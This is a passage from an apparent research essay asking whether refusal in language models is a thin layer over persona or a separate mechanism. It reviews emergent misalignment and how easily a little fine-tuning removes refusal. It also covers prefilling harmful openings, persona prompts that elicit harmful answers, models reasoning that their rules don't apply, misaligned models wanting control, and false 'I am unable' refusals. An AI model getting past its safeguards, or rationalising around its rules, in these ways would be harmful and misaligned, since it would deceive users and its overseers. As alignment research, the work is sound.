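Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models wrote in their reasoning that their rules did not apply to the request. The model without character training did so before 34% of its harmful answers. The character-trained models may have kept their rules but learned to interpret them more narrowly, so that the rules no longer covered these requests. But character training had also taught them to consider their rules while reasoning, so the arguments could be a habit from that training that had little influence on the answers.

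The study covers one model size from one family, with one round of character training for each version of the rules. Its reward applied to only some harmful requests, and the models still refused almost all of the others. It therefore shows that a model can keep most of its character while making a large exception to refusal, but not that it can do so while losing refusal altogether.

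## What different origins imply about which is deeper

If a model learns to represent cruel characters in pretraining and learns to refuse mostly in chat training, those representations may be deeper than refusal, depending on what "deeper" means. The word can refer to when the model learned something, how hard it is to remove, how much of the model's behaviour it affects, or where it comes in the chain of causes that produces an answer.

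### Four meanings of "deeper"

Models learn personas before they learn to refuse. The evil vector in OLMo-3 already worked after 0.22% of pretraining, while most models start to refuse reliably only in chat training. But models also seem to learn which requests are harmful before they learn to refuse, so personas aren't the only thing refusal could be built on.

A trait learned early in training can still be easy to suppress. The persona behind GPT-4o's emergent misalignment probably formed during pretraining, yet fine-tuning on fewer than 200 good answers undid most of the effect of fine-tuning on 6,000 bad ones.

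The persona is also deeper when measured by breadth of effect, because it changes a model's advice, opinions and stated ambitions, whereas refusal mainly determines whether the model answers a request. When each was learned doesn't explain this difference, since a model learns to answer as a polite assistant late, in chat training, and that habit still affects nearly every reply.

The last meaning concerns cause and effect while the model is running. Suppose a model refuses whenever

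$$h - w\,p > 1$$

where $h$ is how harmful the request seems to the model, $p$ is how strongly a compliant persona is active, and $w$ is the strength of the connection between persona and refusal. With $h$ = 3, $p$ = 1 and $w$ = 1, the left side is 2 and the model refuses. If $p$ rises to 3, the left side is 0 and the model complies. The persona then has causal control over refusal and may be much older, but chat training could have created the connection between them. Refusal is also more than a readout of the persona, because it still depends on $h$.

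Zhong and Li's experiments with a compliant persona are consistent with this kind of connection. Much of the persona's effect on refusal arose in Llama's later layers, so a persona that formed early in training can affect refusal late in the network.

Cause and effect can also reverse from one token to the next. The active persona may influence whether an answer opens with "I cannot", but once written, those words influence which persona the rest of the answer expresses.

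### How easily training removes each one

Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of training on either secure code or correct health advice removed nearly all of GPT-4o's misalignment. They call this recovery "emergent re-alignment".

However, the two re-aligned models differed. With further training, the one trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. Health advice had suppressed the broad misalignment but left more of the narrow habit that first produced it. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some were still above their original levels after 180 steps.

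Such a fast recovery suggests that the persona became less active rather than disappearing. If so, a re-aligned model should need fewer bad examples to become misaligned again than it needed the first time. Nadaf found related evidence when he tried to edit the persona out of a model's weights. In one attempt, he removed his persona subspace from the weights that write to the activations, but the edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same steering strength as the unedited one. When he extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay in the space he had cleared. He tried only one way of locating the relevant weights, and it overlapped with the misalignment direction no more than chance would predict, so a better-aimed edit might still work.

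A small amount of training can also remove refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Other models that lost refusal in a similar way could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

These figures come from different models and tests, so they can't show which trait is harder to remove. In both cases, a little training changes the behaviour but appears to leave most of the underlying representation in place.

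### Why researchers call refusal training shallow

Qi and colleagues describe safety training as "shallow" in a further sense, which concerns position in the answer. They compared chat models with their base models token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_t = \sum_k p_k^{\text{chat}} \log \frac{p_k^{\text{chat}}}{p_k^{\text{base}}}$$

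Here $k$ runs over the possible tokens at position $t$. Suppose there are only two, "I" and "Sure". If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If the probabilities at a later position are 0.55 and 0.45 for the chat model and 0.5 each for the base model, the divergence is only about 0.005.

The researchers measured this divergence on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Chat training had made these models very unlikely to begin a harmful answer but had much less effect on how they would continue one. As the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening, the chance that the chat models would continue harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%.

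The opposite experiment, which starts the answer with a refusal, is more informative about base models. With nothing added, the Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the answer started with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A base model has already learned from its pretraining text what usually follows an apology, so chat training can make it much safer just by making the apology likely.

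This result supports the idea that refusal is a thin layer, but it doesn't show that a bad character lies under it. A base model that complies with a harmful request may only be continuing the text in the most likely way. Shallow change isn't specific to refusal either, since *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the same pattern in terms of character. If an answer begins by complying, the model infers that the assistant is someone who is complying and continues accordingly.

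Later papers offer explanations for why the effect is concentrated at the start. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that an early token influences the prediction of every token after it, so weights that affect early tokens receive training signal from many terms of the loss, while weights that matter only for a late token receive much less. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) presents a theorem that if a base model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has begun, SFT and DPO mainly change the predictions for early tokens and leave those for later tokens close to the base model's.

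Different training can extend the change to later tokens. Qi and colleagues increased the divergence at later tokens by training models on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale.

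*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation and commits to a decision before it replies. Most of the change from training occurs in the assessment and peaks around the decision. Replacing the decision with a safer or less safe one changes the reply to match. Refusal in this model therefore depends on an explicit judgement rather than a stock phrase, although training still acts mostly before the reply begins.

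A model still recognizes harm in an answer past the point where its refusal training works. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through an answer, the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. The activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless content more clearly as the answer got longer, and much more clearly than the activations at the model's own words did. A model can therefore represent an answer as harmful while writing it, as one would expect if it represents harm and refusal separately.

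### Three accounts of refusal and character

Three accounts of how refusal relates to persona lead to different predictions. The first treats refusal as a thin layer over a single axis that orders characters from good to bad. The second treats it as one of the assistant character's behaviors, like politeness. The third treats refusal and persona as partly separate mechanisms that influence each other.

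| Account | If the character turns bad | If training removes refusal | Structure of the model's characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin layer over an axis | Refusal falls as the character gets worse | The character stays where it was | One main axis from good to bad |
| Something the character does | Refusal falls if the new character would comply | The character changes to fit the examples | Many characters, with no single axis required |
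| Partly separate mechanisms | Refusal can survive | The character can survive, with some side effects | Persona and refusal have different directions |

The second account follows from the persona selection model, in which chat training refines one of the many characters learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues call that character the Assistant.

One way to predict what a training example will do is to ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. On this view, training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that training on flawed code did not misalign a model when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code.

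This reasoning also applies to how a model declines. Marks and colleagues consider an assistant that must keep its instructions secret. It could say that it has no instructions, or that it can't disclose them. Both answers protect the secret, but Marks and colleagues predict that training on the first would make the Assistant more willing to lie. Many refusals carry a similar risk. The Gemma chat model that Qi and colleagues tested began 96.7% of its answers to harmful requests with "I am unable", which isn't literally true if the model could have answered.

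Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains. They describe one possibility in which the model works like an operating system that runs characters, and chat training adds a content filter to their output. Refusal could then come partly from the filter rather than from the character.

Some of their own observations make a filter plausible. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chat models, the opening of a document about producing a biological weapon, it always changed the subject, even though no assistant was speaking. In another experiment, they had the model complete a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability puzzle and a harmful programming task. It produced the side that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model typically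 gave the two sides about equal probability.

These results could also come from the Assistant's preferences leaking into text by other speakers. Marks and colleagues mention refusal among the features that seem specific to chat models, and they leave open whether such features extend the Assistant character or were learned from scratch. They also warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would make the evidence look too favourable to their model.

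### How well the accounts fit the results

Misaligned models that still refuse, such as Betley's insecure-code models and the two Gemma 3 models, are the main problem for the thin-layer account. If refusal depended only on a model's position on a good-versus-bad axis, it should have fallen in all these models.

The helpful-only GPT-4o fits that account better, since it lost refusal without becoming broadly malicious. The character account can also explain this, because a character who grants every request may be obliging rather than cruel. It can also explain side effects such as the model's unprompted suicide recommendations, which Wang and colleagues think probably came from helpful-only training spreading beyond its intended purpose.

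The character account makes it harder to explain a model that praises dictators but still declines harmful requests. The model may have adopted the character of a saboteur who refuses in order to seem safe, but it is easy to invent such a character after seeing the results. A fairer test would have people predict, from the training examples alone, which requests the character would refuse.

The third account fits these cases. It also fits Khursheed and colleagues' finding that their models kept most of their trained character while learning to answer certain harmful requests. But it predicts less than the other accounts, because mechanisms that are "partly separate" could produce almost any pattern of results. It is more informative when researchers specify where the mechanisms interact, as Zhong and Li do by placing the persona's influence in the later layers.

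On the current evidence, the third account best describes the mechanisms, while the second is useful for predicting how training examples generalise. The two accounts are compatible. Chat training could build separate mechanisms for refusal and for other traits because both help the model portray the same assistant.

### Whether there is a single axis

The thin-layer account requires an axis that orders characters from good to bad, and the closest one researchers have found orders them by how much they resemble the assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 275 roles, from editors to ghosts. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five descriptions of the role, and the researchers averaged its activations over the answers in which it took on the role. They then applied principal component analysis to these averages. This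 method finds the line along which a set of points varies most, then the line at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on.

The first of these lines was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were near one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were near the other. The model's default assistant was close to the extreme of the evaluators' end, but somewhere in the middle on the other lines.

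Distance from the assistant predicted harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, but explained only about 15% to 27% of the variation. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, yet a model that had played the demon gave more harmful answers afterwards, so distance doesn't rank characters from good to bad. Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the assistant's character makes harmful traits possible but not certain.

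A single axis also doesn't capture most of the differences between roles. Explaining 70% of the variation took between 4 and 19 axes, depending on the model. The result also depends on which roles the researchers included. A list with more saints and murderers might have produced a stronger moral axis.

The axis seems to predate chat training. When the Gemma base model processed the chat model's role-play, it produced nearly the same main axes. Since the chat model had written the text, this shows only that the base model represents the differences between the characters. Steering is better evidence. When the researchers added the chat model's assistant direction to two base models, the base models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and as friendly or kind. Chat training seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful human characters.

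Misaligned models misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues measured several kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that each of their ten persona features produced a different mixture. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a wish for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's mixture of misbehaviour matched the mixture produced by any single feature.

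Even so, the features' directions are more alike than those of random features, and the rise in the toxic persona feature alone separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the study. Nadaf found even more in common among three models trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations had moved in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. But all three had learned to give dangerous advice, so they may share recklessness rather than badness in general.

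Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training damages a model's ability to tell characters apart, in addition to moving it from one character to another. They asked models to play 100 ordinary people, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and to rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each.

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave 73% of its ratings at the two ends of the scale, up from 19%. Its ratings for the same person and statement also became less consistent. Training on secure code raised the share of extreme ratings to 48%, so fine-tuning of any kind accounts for part of the increase. The two kinds of training differed more on a personality questionnaire, where extreme ratings rose from 29.8% to 60.4% after insecure code and fell slightly, to 27.1%, after secure code.

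They also measured how many directions the model uses to represent different people, with a quantity called the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures the variation along one direction. If four directions have a variation of 1 each, the ratio is 4, and if one has 7 and the other three have 1 each, it is about 1.9. Moving every character the same distance towards evil would leave the ratio unchanged. In the last layer of a large Qwen3 model, training on insecure code lowered the ratio by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all layers, the difference was about half a percentage point, and the researchers trained the model only once on each dataset. The behavioural evidence for collapse is therefore stronger than the evidence from activations.

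The misaligned models also answered differently from models playing a villain. When the original models played toxic characters, they gave low ratings to statements about care and fairness. Most misaligned models, answering as themselves, rated nearly everything highly. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that collapse and a shift towards bad characters can happen together. But a model whose characters have blurred has no well-defined position on an axis from good to bad.

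There is good evidence that several kinds of misalignment share a component, but little evidence that this component is the main way a model's characters differ. A good-versus-bad direction might still matter among the characters close to the assistant, even if it is not the main difference across the whole range of characters.

### Whether refusal training improves character

If refusal is a thin layer over the character, more refusal training should strengthen refusal without changing the character. If refusal is something the character does, the training's effect on character should depend on what the refusals suggest about the speaker. Declining out of care for a possible victim suggests a good character, while falsely claiming to be unable suggests a dishonest one. If the mechanisms are partly separate, refusal training should have some effect on character, but developers can't rely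 on that effect.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing safety-trained and helpful-only models, and it weighs against the idea that refusal training protects character. Safety training reduced emergent misalignment only under reinforcement learning.

The quality of the refusals may matter more than their number. Researchers could test this by training some copies of a model to decline requests with honest reasons and others to decline the same requests by falsely claiming inability. If the copies later differed in honesty or in how easily training on bad advice misaligned them, that would be strong evidence for the character account.

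### Whether character training secures refusal

If the thin-layer account is right, a model with a good enough character should refuse without further training. The character account implies the same, but only if the model stays in character. On the third account, a good character helps, but refusal needs its own training and tests.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of steering models towards the assistant, using 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Steering made harmful answers much rarer. It increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model gave a harmless answer. For example, when told to play a violent eco-extremist and asked how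 to disrupt businesses, the steered Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators.

They also developed a gentler method, activation capping, which intervenes only when the model drifts too far:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the unit-length assistant direction, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed along it. With $\tau$ = 2, an activation at 0.5 along the direction moves up to 2, and one at 3 doesn't change. Applying this minimum to a band of layers roughly 70% to 90% of the way through the network reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on other tasks. If the starting rate is between 65% and 89%, the model still gives harmful answers to roughly a quarter to a third of the prompts after a reduction of that size.

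A stable character therefore prevents a good deal of harm, often without a refusal, but it doesn't replace refusal. It can also fail while staying mostly intact, as in Khursheed and colleagues' models, which reasoned that the character's rules did not apply to the request.

Marks and colleagues recommend shaping character earlier, by adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data. They cite Tice and colleagues as evidence that text about good AI behaviour improves the finished assistant and text about bad AI behaviour makes it worse, though only the improvement was consistent. Even the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment, so a character that a model learns early still needs protection from later training.
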